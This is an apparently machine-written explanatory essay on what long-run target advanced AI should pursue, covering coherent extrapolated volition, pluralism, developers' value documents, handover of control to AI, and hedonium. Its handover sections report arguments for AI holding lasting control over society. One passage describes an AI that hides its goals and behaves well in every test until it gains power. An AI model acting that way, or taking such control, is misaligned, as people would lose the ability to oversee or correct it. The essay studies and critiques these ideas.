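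Bargaining can also reward the worst people. In an early version of the parliamentary model, if the delegates fail to agree, one of them becomes dictator at random. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with showing why this is dangerous. Suppose 99% of people would create a heaven for everyone, worth +1 to each person, and 1% would create a hell for everyone else, worth −100. For someone in the majority, the random dictator is worth

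0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

which is slightly worse than having nothing. The majority would therefore give up almost the whole future to avoid it. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out the random dictator as a starting point for the bargaining. More generally, a procedure that counts strong wishes needs some limit on what a wish to harm others can buy.

A cruel majority would be harder to deal with. An Arbital article describes a case in which 90% of people, even after reflection, would be happy to own artificial people as slaves. In 2004 Yudkowsky refused to add a bill of rights to prevent such outcomes, because he thought that this would amount to taking over the world and that anyone who wrote down ten rights would get some of them wrong. The later Arbital article lets the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the project veto the result. The AI then tries again without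 the parts of people that would disregard others if they had the power. This veto would make artificial people much safer, as long as the contributors cared about them. But it also gives a special vote to the people who build the AI, which the original proposal was designed to avoid.

### Would people's wishes cohere?

Yudkowsky's case for coherence is that many disagreements rest on factual mistakes, or on impulses people would rather not have. He also thinks hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. For example, Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other pull in opposite directions, but people who love everyone pull the same way.

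Even a single person's values might be impossible to reconcile. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends I*, starts from a future in which everyone lies in bed with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Most of us would reject this because it leaves nothing to strive for. We might prefer a future F₁ in which something worthwhile is missing and people strive for it. But a future F₂ that contains the missing thing must be better, or the thing would not have been worth striving for. By the same reasoning, a future F₃ that supplies what F₂ lacks is better still, and eventually we may be back in bed with the electrodes, in which case no future would satisfy us.

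A commenter on Häggström's post replies that the whole sequence of choosing a goal, struggling and succeeding could be good for us. If so, filling every gap at once would remove something valuable, and F₂ need not be better than F₁. This seems to answer this particular puzzle, but not Häggström's broader worry that some other contradiction in our values might have no solution.

If people's wishes did not cohere at all, Yudkowsky would have the AI stop. He would allow its designers perhaps three attempts at defining the procedure. According to Arbital, total failure is unlikely, because people who disagree about pizza toppings still agree that they don't want to be poisoned. The AI could protect them from poisoning without choosing their toppings.

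That is reassuring about everyday life, but less so about the choice of a long-run target. People can eat different pizzas, but the same galaxy can't be both filled with hedonium and left empty, and people who disagree about which to choose may still disagree once they know all the facts. So the procedure could prevent disasters but offer little guidance on which target to pursue. Yudkowsky might not mind, since he guessed that people would want its help in emergencies but would rather decide their own future.

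People who disagree about what advanced AI should ultimately aim at may still agree on some policies. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change the policies that people with very different values already favour. For instance, almost anyone's aims would suffer if rival developers abandoned safety in a race, so almost everyone has reason to care more than usual about preventing such a race. This approach is modest, but it doesn't require working out what anyone would want if they were better informed.

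Nobody can yet build an AI that carries out Yudkowsky's procedure, and Arbital advises against trying to build one first. A commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* doubts that it will ever matter, because developers would rather align AI with their own goals than with everyone's. The reply is that building an AI that follows instructions would not stop somebody from later building one that rules on behalf of a group. Meanwhile, developers have to decide which values to train into the systems people already use.

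### Plural values or a common floor?

Developers often train AI systems by asking people which of several answers they prefer. This method usually averages out their disagreements, so some researchers favour pluralistic alignment, which is meant to preserve them. A pluralistic system might present the range of reasonable views on a question, adopt the outlook a user asks for, or give each answer about as often as people in a given population would.

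Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that this is the wrong target because people's actual values are often bad. They want every system to meet a minimum standard that no local majority can lower. They say the AI should solve the user's real problem as competently as possible while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Above that minimum, they welcome pluralism, both in conventions such as date formats and in real trade-offs such as economic growth against conservation.

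The best evidence for a floor concerns accuracy and honesty. People who rate answers tend to reward agreement more than correction, so systems trained on their ratings learn to flatter. The same people say they want honest machines, and a floor would hold systems to that stated preference even when the ratings favor flattery.

The survey evidence is more mixed. Kazeev and Phan report that about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say people commonly get jobs through personal connections, and that 68% of Europeans agree that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. But these are beliefs about how society works, and people who hold them may hate the practice. Two other findings are better evidence of people's values. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable, and roughly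 30% of adults worldwide think children need physical punishment.

The proposed floor may also not exclude the values that Kazeev and Phan most object to. Their examples are domestic violence, caste segregation and the persecution of gay people. But hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a state can enforce a cruel law predictably and without favouritism. An AI could help with either while being accurate, honest, competent and lawful. To rule this out, the floor would need a principle about how people may treat one another. Kazeev and Phan rely on external benchmarks when critics call their floor culturally biased, and such a principle has no benchmark of that kind.

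In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) defend a more pluralistic approach. The group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They want AI to help people flourish as well as avoid harm, but warn that a system with hidden ideas about the good life could easily become paternalistic. They therefore think users and communities should choose what it helps them become. One user might ask it to hold them to their long-term goals, while another might want it to simply follow instructions. The researchers also want many legitimate centres of oversight, so that no single institution decides what counts as flourishing.

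The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Laukkonen and colleagues insist on safety and reject the idea that AI should satisfy every preference, and Kazeev and Phan leave most everyday disagreements to local choice. They differ most over people whose values still fall below the floor after reflection. Neither approach settles the long-run target. Letting users decide works well for how each person lives, but not for a future that everyone has to share. The floor restricts how an AI may pursue its goals, so an honest, law-abiding machine could still work towards either hedonium or the survival of humanity.

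### What the developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the values they want their models to have. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for how models behave. The Model Spec includes a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users. Within the limits OpenAI sets, a model should normally follow instructions.

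A chain of command settles whose instructions a model should follow, but leaves open what the long-run target should be, including whether the future should contain as much happiness as possible or whether humans should be part of it. OpenAI does have a view about who should control AI. In March it rejected a future in which a few people control AI or hold its benefits, and said that more people should be able to help shape the technology.

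Anthropic likewise presents *Claude's constitution* as a detailed description of the values and behaviour it intends for its model, Claude, so this document too describes a character rather than a future to aim for. Amanda Askell wrote most of it and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. Many other people and several Claude models also contributed, so AI systems have already had some part in deciding what AI should value.

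By Yudkowsky's standard, the people who write these documents have a much larger vote than everyone else. They could reply that somebody has to write the first version, which is also true of his procedure. It helps that a company can revise a document about conduct, as OpenAI has done with the Model Spec, though at present the company also decides whether to revise it.

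## Should the choice be left to the AI itself?

Companies that write down values for their models have to take positions on unsettled moral questions. A superintelligence might answer these questions better than its makers, so perhaps they should tell it to work out what is right and then do it. Bostrom discusses two proposals of this kind in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*.

### Moral rightness and moral permissibility

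Under Bostrom's moral rightness proposal, the AI aims to do whatever is morally right and uses its greater intelligence to find out what that is. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI instead acts on people's better-informed wishes, so someone has to decide whose wishes to include and how far those wishes must agree. The moral rightness proposal avoids these awkward choices. The AI would also refuse to do something monstrous, even if humanity still wanted it after long reflection.

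Designers who leave this choice to the AI may not know what they are asking for. Philosophers disagree about what "morally right" means, and an AI with a slightly wrong definition could do terrible things. There may also be no moral facts for the AI to find, or people may not like the ones that exist. For example, if it is true that we should produce as much pleasure as possible, the AI would turn all available matter, including our bodies, into hedonium.

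Bostrom's moral permissibility proposal is less demanding. The AI considers only morally permissible actions and takes the one that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. It shuts itself down if moral realism is false, if the instruction has no clear meaning, or if it was wrong to build an AI with this goal. On most people's moral views, humanity could permissibly do many different things with the future, so much would depend on our wishes.

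Strict utilitarians, however, think that only the best available action is permissible. If they are right, the AI would have to do exactly what it would have done under the moral rightness proposal. Bostrom leans towards a compromise in which the AI turns almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but leaves the Milky Way to us. By his count, a hundred billion galaxies would still go to pleasure, so the loss would be about one part in a hundred billion. A strict utilitarian has to call even that loss wrong. Anyone who would accept the compromise anyway cares a lot about morality but doesn't always put it first, and should hesitate to give an AI either of these goals.

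### The case for handover

An AI could aim to do right and still take orders from people. In a handover, people would instead deliberately give AI lasting control over the direction of society, while they lived on. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest essay for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that we should aim for a handover once AIs have passed certain tests.

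The argument for leaving the choice to an AI starts from the claim that it could, in principle, be far more virtuous than any person. Evolution shaped human character without regard for morality, whereas engineers can try to make an AI compassionate and honourable from the start. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people. This is weak evidence, because developers train AIs to be pleasant in conversation, and that is a poor test of how an AI would treat people it governed.

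AIs may also make better and faster decisions than people. After superintelligence arrives, somebody will have to divide up the resources of space without wasting them on rivalry, and stop small groups from using new technology to threaten whole civilisations. Some of these decisions may be too urgent for a person to think through. That is a good reason to delegate a lot of work to AIs, but it is not enough to justify giving them lasting control. People already delegate urgent decisions to pilots and central bankers while keeping the right to replace them.

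Bentham's Bulldog adds that people would get the most important moral questions wrong even with good advice. Past societies oppressed, tortured and went to war without need, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. Nearly all sentient beings are wild animals, for example, yet they count for almost nothing in our decisions. If an AI adviser told us that their suffering mattered a lot, most people would probably carry on as before. An AI that preserved our present values would preserve such mistakes too, so Bentham's Bulldog wants one that keeps revising its values in response to argument.

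The essay includes some rough guesses about the stakes. A world run on a fair compromise between reasonable moral views might have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and a world that nobody steers by any moral view less than 10% of that. Bentham's Bulldog expects this last kind of world if humans stay in charge. So call the best world 100 and human control 1, and let *p* be the chance that a handover leads to the best world. If a failed handover is worth nothing, handover is the better bet whenever *p* is above 1%. If a failure would be as bad as the best world is good, it is the better bet only when

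100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > 1

which means that *p* must be above 50.5%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how bad human rule and a failed handover would be, and nobody has good evidence about either. It also matters that people who keep control now can still hand it over later.

Before any handover, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives. Their preferences should be stable and change only for good reasons, and professional philosophers should perhaps rate them, in a survey, as better at philosophy than the best humans. They should also have made good decisions in smaller matters, such as running a company. For a time, people should make the big decisions in consultation with them.

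Bentham's Bulldog compares keeping people in charge, with AIs as advisers, to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison works for questions of fact, where the more capable party is usually right. It is less convincing for the choice of a target, because a beginner and Carlsen both want to win, while people and an AI may aim for different futures. The wild animals example has the same difficulty. Handing the choice to the AI would make the most difference where the AI did something that most people opposed.

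### Government as a service

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, defends handover in a way that gives more weight to what humans want. His essay *Against Against Handover* separates handover from successionism, as the newsletter writer Michael Parekh explains in *AI* (2026). Supporters of handover can still put human interests first and think that aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best.

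Alexander sees the state as a service provider. On this view, people should judge a government by how well it supplies safety, courts and roads, and it need not matter whether a human is in charge. He offers five versions of AI government, from weakest to strongest: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". The first name refers to Turkey, where the army long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic and removed governments it thought had betrayed it. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud.

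In the "God" version, once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". This leaves even more to the AI than Bostrom's proposals do, since the request doesn't mention morality or what people want. Someone could accept an AI with narrow powers and still reject the "God" version.

The idea of the state as a service provider also has a limit. Unhappy phone customers can switch companies, and voters can dismiss a government. If a superintelligence with full control served people badly, they would have no alternative.

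### Self-government and consent

Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects to handing control to AI even if it serves people extremely well. People would live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean then, or when most of humanity would have consented to the handover.

Her objection holds even if people govern badly. A colony's inhabitants would have a claim to govern themselves even if an empire could do it more competently. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that such claims have much weight of their own. Few people object that children cannot vote, and nobody thinks that researchers need a public vote before choosing which cancer treatments to develop. We also hand power to elected representatives. But children grow up and representatives face re-election, so neither case is like permanent rule by AI.

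Bentham's Bulldog's stronger reply is that humans' right to govern themselves is not a right to govern digital minds, which may one day vastly outnumber people. Giving digital minds political rights would be one gradual and orderly way to hand over control, since they would soon outnumber human voters. Another option is a bargain in which humans keep the solar system and AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. This would answer much of Teslo's objection, as long as the AIs kept the bargain once they were strong enough to break it.

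In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), Jack Despain Zhou, a writer who says he is no specialist, refuses to consent to leaving the choice to an AI. He argues that no complex mind has a single will that an AI could carry out, because people and societies are coalitions of competing wishes. If one power settles these conflicts forever, some people will never get what they want, and he thinks they are right to resist. He would trust no human or machine with absolute power because, in his view, everyone who seeks power puts their own interests first.

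That last claim is too strong as a prediction about AI, since engineers might build a system without such interests. Zhou's point about permanent losers is harder to answer. In a democracy, the losing side can organise and win later. An AI that kept reflecting might adopt the losers' view, but they could no longer make that happen themselves.

A recent poll gives some idea of whether Americans would consent. Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026) summarises the answers in *Building an unpopular world* as follows.

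| Position | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans making all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all | 45% |

Small changes in a question can affect such figures. Max Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of attitudes to AI in general and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can. In a Pew survey with a middle option, 37% chose it, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, so the direction of the Blue Rose results is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

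The poll cannot show that handover would be wrong, and Bentham's Bulldog expects people to oppose some of what a wise AI would do. But anyone who wants the public to consent to a handover would have to win over a majority, at least in the United States, and political rights for AIs seem an especially unpopular first step.

### Checking the AI before giving up control

Alexander's "God" version assumes that people can become confident that an AI is aligned, and Teslo asks how they could. An AI that secretly wanted power would have good reason to behave well in every test until it had that power. Running a company well is some evidence of good character, but such an AI would gain much more from controlling the world than from misusing a company.

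Bentham's Bulldog suggests two kinds of evidence. AIs might repeatedly behave well in important situations where they could have misbehaved, or researchers might learn to read their motives from their internal workings. The second would be much more convincing if the methods become good enough. The blogger also expects that in 500 years we will either know whether we have solved alignment or be dead. But survival would not prove much, because an AI could keep people alive and still steer the rest of the future towards something they would hate.

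It is also unclear how capable the AI should be before people defer to it. Bentham's Bulldog would turn over most decisions only to AIs vastly more intelligent than humans. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a narrower task, in which AIs do nearly all the work of building their successors, handling other risks and planning strategy. It says deferring is safest when the AIs are only slightly more capable than the task requires. A more intelligent AI may make better decisions, but it is also better at hiding its goals.

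Even an honest AI could be hard to check on moral questions. If it recommended something bizarre, people might not be able to tell whether it had made a moral discovery or a mistake. Philosophers could judge its arguments on familiar problems, but they would be least able to judge the conclusions that went furthest beyond their own, which are supposed to make leaving the choice to the AI worthwhile.

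One safeguard would be a legal way for humans to take back control, which the blogger Bentham's Bulldog compares to a constitutional convention. The blogger also asks why it should be safer to start with humans in power than with AI in power, if either could later hand power to the other, given that humans have kept bad institutions going for very long periods. People in power can give it up when they choose, but once a superintelligence has it, they can get it back only if the AI cooperates, whatever the law says. The legal safeguard therefore works only if people were right to trust the AI.

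### Is there a stable alternative?

Some people acknowledge all these problems and still expect a handover. An employee of a leading AI company told Teslo that he did not prefer permanent rule by AI but could see no other option once superintelligence existed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doesn't want a handover either. But in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he argues that every alternative he has seen involves something worse or would soon fall apart. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence.

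Competition makes it difficult to keep the choice with humans. If AIs make better and faster decisions, a company or country that insists on human approval will fall behind one that does not. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who wants people to stay in control, suggests using AI to monitor AI, with aligned systems staying far enough ahead of misaligned ones to contain them. Mowshowitz points out that this would require a limit on the pace of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. More modestly, the safety organisation Apollo Research wants governments to find out quickly how much AI companies have automated their own work, so that control does not pass to AI without anyone outside the companies noticing.

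Mowshowitz's challenge is serious for people who want both superintelligence and human rule, but it has less force against those who would give up superintelligence. Teslo thinks there is a case for pausing development if building AI at the current speed leads directly to the futures that people reject, and 58% of the Blue Rose sample would stop AI from advancing altogether. But a pause would also have to be stable, and rival companies and states would be tempted to break it. Even if Mowshowitz is right that handover may be hard to avoid, that is not a reason to welcome it.

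### The dispute over Anthropic

Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside AI companies supports some form of handover, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at those companies. This is her impression from conversations in San Francisco, not a survey finding.

The companies' intentions became a subject of public dispute in November 2026. On 25 November Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that top AI executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic that humanity should "surrender some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Critics told Axios that this was a slippery slope towards giving up free will. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) names Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI as two executives who have warned against losing control.

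Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Amanda Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination.

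Axios and Amodei could both be right. Axios said that a view about giving up some decisions to AI was common among Anthropic's staff, while Amodei denied holding a much stronger view. Mowshowitz calls the Axios framing uncharitable, because people already let an AI make some decisions whenever they use it to write code. He also finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements.

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Parekh mentions that Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, said in 2025 that he expected a "handoff". Critics also cite an Anthropic slide that came out in litigation and contains the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that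 the company fully approved it.

Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues instead that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone else. In a September interview with CBS, Amodei said that he favoured some kind of oversight or joint governance by elected governments, but that it would take years. He has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

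## Should a powerful AI maximise well-being?

Maximising well-being is the simplest goal to state for advanced AI. But if well-being is pleasure, there is a short argument that a powerful AI should turn the universe into something with no people in it.

1. Well-being consists only in pleasure and the absence of pain.
2. One outcome is better than another if it contains a larger sum of well-being.
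3. A powerful AI should bring about the best outcome it can.
4. Matter arranged specially for pleasure produces more of it, for the same energy, than anything else does.
5. So a powerful AI should turn all the matter and energy it can reach into matter of this kind.

This matter is called hedonium. According to EA Forum's *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 essay, along with "dolorium" for matter that produces as much pain as possible. Some writers imagine a "utilitronium shockwave", which Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) describes as self-copying probes spreading hedonium across the galaxy at close to the speed of light. This is far more drastic than David Pearce's idea of redesigning minds to run on degrees of pleasure, or "gradients of bliss".

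The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. People who believe in rights will reject the third, because it would let the AI convert people by force. But rights mainly protect those who already exist, and most of the universe is empty as far as we know, so an AI that respected everyone's rights would still have to decide what to do with the empty part.

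### Why humans drop out of the sum

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The other numbers in this table are invented. A joule is the energy that one watt supplies in one second.

| Mind | Power | Pleasure per second | Pleasure per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 watts | 1 unit | 0.05 units |
| Efficient blissful mind | 2 watts | 50 units | 25 units |

Suppose the AI has 160 billion watts of power, which is what 8 billion human brains use. If it uses all of that power on humans, they feel 8 billion units of pleasure a second. The same power would run 80 billion blissful minds, which together would feel 4 trillion units a second, or 500 times as much.

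You might expect the best plan to include at least a few humans. Let *h* be the share of the power that goes to them. The pleasure from each joule is then

0.05*h* + 25(1 − *h*) = 25 − 24.95*h*

which is highest when *h* is zero. Every human the AI keeps takes the power of ten blissful minds, so the AI gives up 500 units a second to get one. Making people happier would not help unless each of them felt more than 500 units a second. Nor does the gap have to be this large. If the blissful minds were only 1% more efficient, the AI would still do best to spend everything on them. The example is also generous to humans, who need bodies, food and houses as well as brains.

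In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) reach the same result. On a simple utilitarian view, we should give such minds everything and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful to them. Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend this. The result depends on each extra blissful mind adding as much value as the one before, and some of the best objections are to that assumption.

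### Is pleasure the only thing that is good for us?

Nozick's experience machine is the best-known argument that people care about more than how their lives feel. He expected most of us to refuse a lifetime of perfect simulated experiences. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put the case to 79 first-year students in New Zealand, and 84% preferred reality.

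People's preferences do not prove what is good for them. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains, the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, on which so many people care about living in reality because it is good for them. Experimenters have therefore looked for other explanations of this preference. About a third of the students who refused to enter the machine gave reasons that broke the rules of the case, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people, although the question was only about their own good. Philosophers do not seem to be much better at sticking to the case. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had imagined the case incorrectly in some way, compared with 39% of other people.

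Another explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the thought experiment, as The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine, then asked whether they wanted to unplug. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Half of the Monaco group chose to stay, although nearly all of them should have left if people cared a great deal about reality, since their real lives would be pleasant too.

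De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that biases such as this one may explain why people refuse Nozick's machine. But each of his groups had only 24 students, so the difference between the 54% who chose reality in one group and the 50% in another is one student. Students in the prison group may also have stayed plugged in because prison is miserable. And anyone who unplugs loses everyone they have ever known, which is a good reason to hesitate even without bias.

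Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. In his version, a stranger named Boris has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one permanently. When students were asked what would be best for Boris himself, 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% in Nozick's version. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes about 16 percentage points of the difference to removing irrelevant details, another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 more to dividing Boris's past equally.

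However, Boris's life in the machine is also much more enjoyable, so people could choose it for him and still think reality has some value. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) therefore used a case in which the two lives are equally happy. Of 81 people, 73 chose reality for Boris, and most of the others had ticked the wrong box or misread the case.

| Case | People asked | Chose the machine |
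|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine, for yourself | 79 | 16% |
| You are already in it, and know nothing about your real life | 24 | 46% |
| You are already in it, and are really in prison | 24 | 87% |
| You are already in it, and are really a rich artist in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, who would be happier in the machine | 82 | 55% |
| Boris, who would be equally happy in either | 81 | 10% |
| A machine for yourself, in a 2018 survey | 140 | 42% |
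| The same, but your family and friends have all entered their own machines | 101 | 68% |

Rowland's result is less decisive against hedonism than it looks. His survey had no option for people who thought the two lives equally good, though he replies that only one of those who chose reality said in their comments that it made no difference. A harder problem is that Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, call this the freebie problem. Even someone who thinks there is only a small chance that reality matters should choose it if they give up nothing by doing so.

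The last two rows suggest that much of what people value in reality is other people. If their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% of respondents would accept a place in one. A hedonist can say that life without them would be lonely, while an objective-list theorist can say that real friendship is itself good for us. We can't tell from the survey who is right.

Together, the studies suggest that most people think contact with reality is good for them but will trade it for enough pleasure. Their attachment to reality is therefore weaker than Nozick supposed. This matters for the argument about AI because, even if one unit of contact with reality is worth ten of pleasure, five hundred units of pleasure would outweigh it. But people who would plug into the machine have not accepted hedonism, let alone hedonium. The machine offers the experience of love affairs,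 novels and mountain walks, and hedonium need not contain any experience of that sort.

### An argument in favour of hedonism

Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, argues for hedonism by imagining lives that have everything except pleasure. A woman might, for example, be in severe pain all her life and never enjoy anything, but understand the universe better than anyone and have devoted friends. An objective-list theorist thinks her knowledge and friendships are good for her. Pummer finds it hard to believe that enough of them could make her life better than any given happy life. He thinks that with enough pain and no pleasure, there must be some limit to how well a life can go, however much knowledge it contains.

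An objective-list theorist can accept such a limit, but has to say where it begins. Suppose it applies only to lives with at least 1,000 units of pain. Now compare a life with exactly 1,000 units and one with 999.99, and give both people the same enormous amount of extra knowledge. The second life can become as good as you like, while the first soon reaches the limit. So a tiny amount of extra pain could make an unlimited difference to how well someone's life goes. Pummer considers several ways to fix this, such as also requiring some pleasure, and finds similar jumps in them. Hedonists avoid the problem because they think knowledge in itself adds nothing to well-being.

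One reply to Pummer's argument is that knowledge and friendship can add only a limited amount to any life, including a happy one. A generous limit would make little difference to human lives, which are too short to come near it. It would matter more for a superintelligence that went on learning for a million years. So Pummer's argument makes objective-list theories less attractive, but it doesn't leave hedonism as the only option.

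### Rejecting hedonism may not save humans

If hedonism is false, a powerful AI that maximised well-being would have less reason to make hedonium, but it might still have little reason to keep humans. Shulman and Bostrom use the term super-beneficiary for a being that gets far more well-being than a human does from the same resources. They describe nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, and every major theory of well-being allows for some of them.

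| Theory of well-being | What a digital mind might have that we do not |
|---|---|
| Any theory | Quick reproduction by copying, a low cost of living, and thousands of years of experience in one calendar year |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for more of its life, and pleasures more intense than any human brain can feel |
| Desire theory | Desires that are very strong, or very easy to satisfy |
| Objective-list theory | Greater knowledge, deeper and longer friendships, and more elaborate achievements |

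Finally, a mind much larger or smaller than ours might turn resources into well-being more efficiently. It would be a surprising coincidence if the best size were exactly the human one.

Digital minds could greatly increase total well-being just by needing fewer resources than humans, even if each mind is no happier than we are. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month would keep ten digital minds going for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

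Engineers might also be able to make minds much happier than ours. Evolution gave us pleasure and pain to keep us reproducing, so hunger limits how much we enjoy food, and boredom wears away most other pleasures. Our pains may also be stronger than our pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal can improve them nearly as much. An engineered mind might feel pleasures as intense as our worst agonies. This is speculative, but nothing in our psychology suggests that we are close to the upper limit of pleasure.

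Some of the other ways to maximise well-being look like cheating. A digital mind might want only that there be at least fourteen stars, and so already have everything it wants. Many desire theorists would exclude this desire as unreasonable, but designers could instead give a mind ordinary desires for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy them with few resources in a virtual world. An AI that accepted an objective-list theory would try to fill the universe with brilliant, affectionate minds. Many people would consider that a much better future than hedonium, though it may not include humans.

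### Is a larger sum always better?

Nozick also objected to utilitarianism in general. He imagined utility monsters, who gain far more from any sacrifice than the rest of us lose by it. If we ought to maximise total well-being, we seem to have to sacrifice ourselves to them. The philosopher Derek Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine a single life millions of times better than the best human one, but easy to imagine millions of lives. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries are essentially utility monsters that someone might actually build, though the pair consider the older name insulting.

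Non-utilitarians face a version of this problem too. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income because AI has taken their jobs, and digital minds have an equal claim to it. Digital minds can multiply very quickly, so an equal payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead spent the money where it buys the most life, it would fund a year of a digital mind's life before a day of a human's. To avoid these outcomes, it would have to favour humans or restrict how digital minds reproduce, and it would be hard to defend treating people in either way.

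One response, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, is that morality gives us reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people. On a strict version, an AI has no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and may have a duty not to if they would harm people who already exist. But the same view seems to imply that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people born centuries from now, since our actions affect which people will be born. The response also stops working once super-beneficiaries exist, because their happiness then matters too.

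The most famous objection to total utilitarianism is Parfit's repugnant conclusion. World A contains 10 billion people with wonderful lives, each worth 100 units of well-being, for a total of 1 trillion. World Z contains 200 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.01 units each, for a total of 2 trillion. Parfit pictured them eating potatoes and listening to Muzak. Z has the larger total, so a total utilitarian has to say that it is better.

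We can get from A to something like Z by a series of apparent improvements, so it is hard to simply say that A is better.

1. Raise everyone in A from 100 to 101, and add 10 billion people at 1 unit each. The original people are better off, and the new ones have lives worth living.
2. Replace this unequal world with one where all 20 billion people have 52 units. Both the total and the average go up, and nobody is worse off than anyone else.
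3. Repeat the process, adding people at lower and lower levels, until everyone's life is barely worth living.

Anyone who thinks that Z is worse than A has to reject one of the steps, or deny that a series of improvements must end in something better. Total utilitarians accept all the steps and conclude that Z is better. Some think that our intuitions are unreliable because we cannot picture 200 trillion lives. That is a fair point about large numbers, but it is also a reason to be wary of giving an AI a target whose results we cannot picture.

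### A universe of copies

Many people object to hedonium because it would be monotonous. They worry that an AI that found the most efficient kind of happy mind would make copies of it and nothing else. They can object to this even if they suppose that the minds are never bored.

William MacAskill develops this objection in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He compares a world full of excellent and very different lives with one that contains the same number of copies of the best of those lives. The varied world seems better to him, but most theories of population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different people in them, imply the reverse. Raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its happiest person would surely be an improvement. Replacing all these people with copies of that person would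 then leave the levels of well-being unchanged, so a theory based only on those levels has to count the two worlds as equally good. Such a theory therefore implies that the world of copies is better than the original varied world.

MacAskill suggests that variety may be valuable in itself, and not only because it keeps people interested and helps them discover better ways to live. He asks you to imagine choosing a very long life for yourself. You could relive your single best moment over and over, with no memory of having had it before, or you could have a wide range of wonderful experiences, each slightly less good. He thinks most of us would choose the range even if boredom were impossible. If variety matters within a life, it may matter across lives too. He also points out that Michelangelo's original *David* seems worth more than the thousandth replica.

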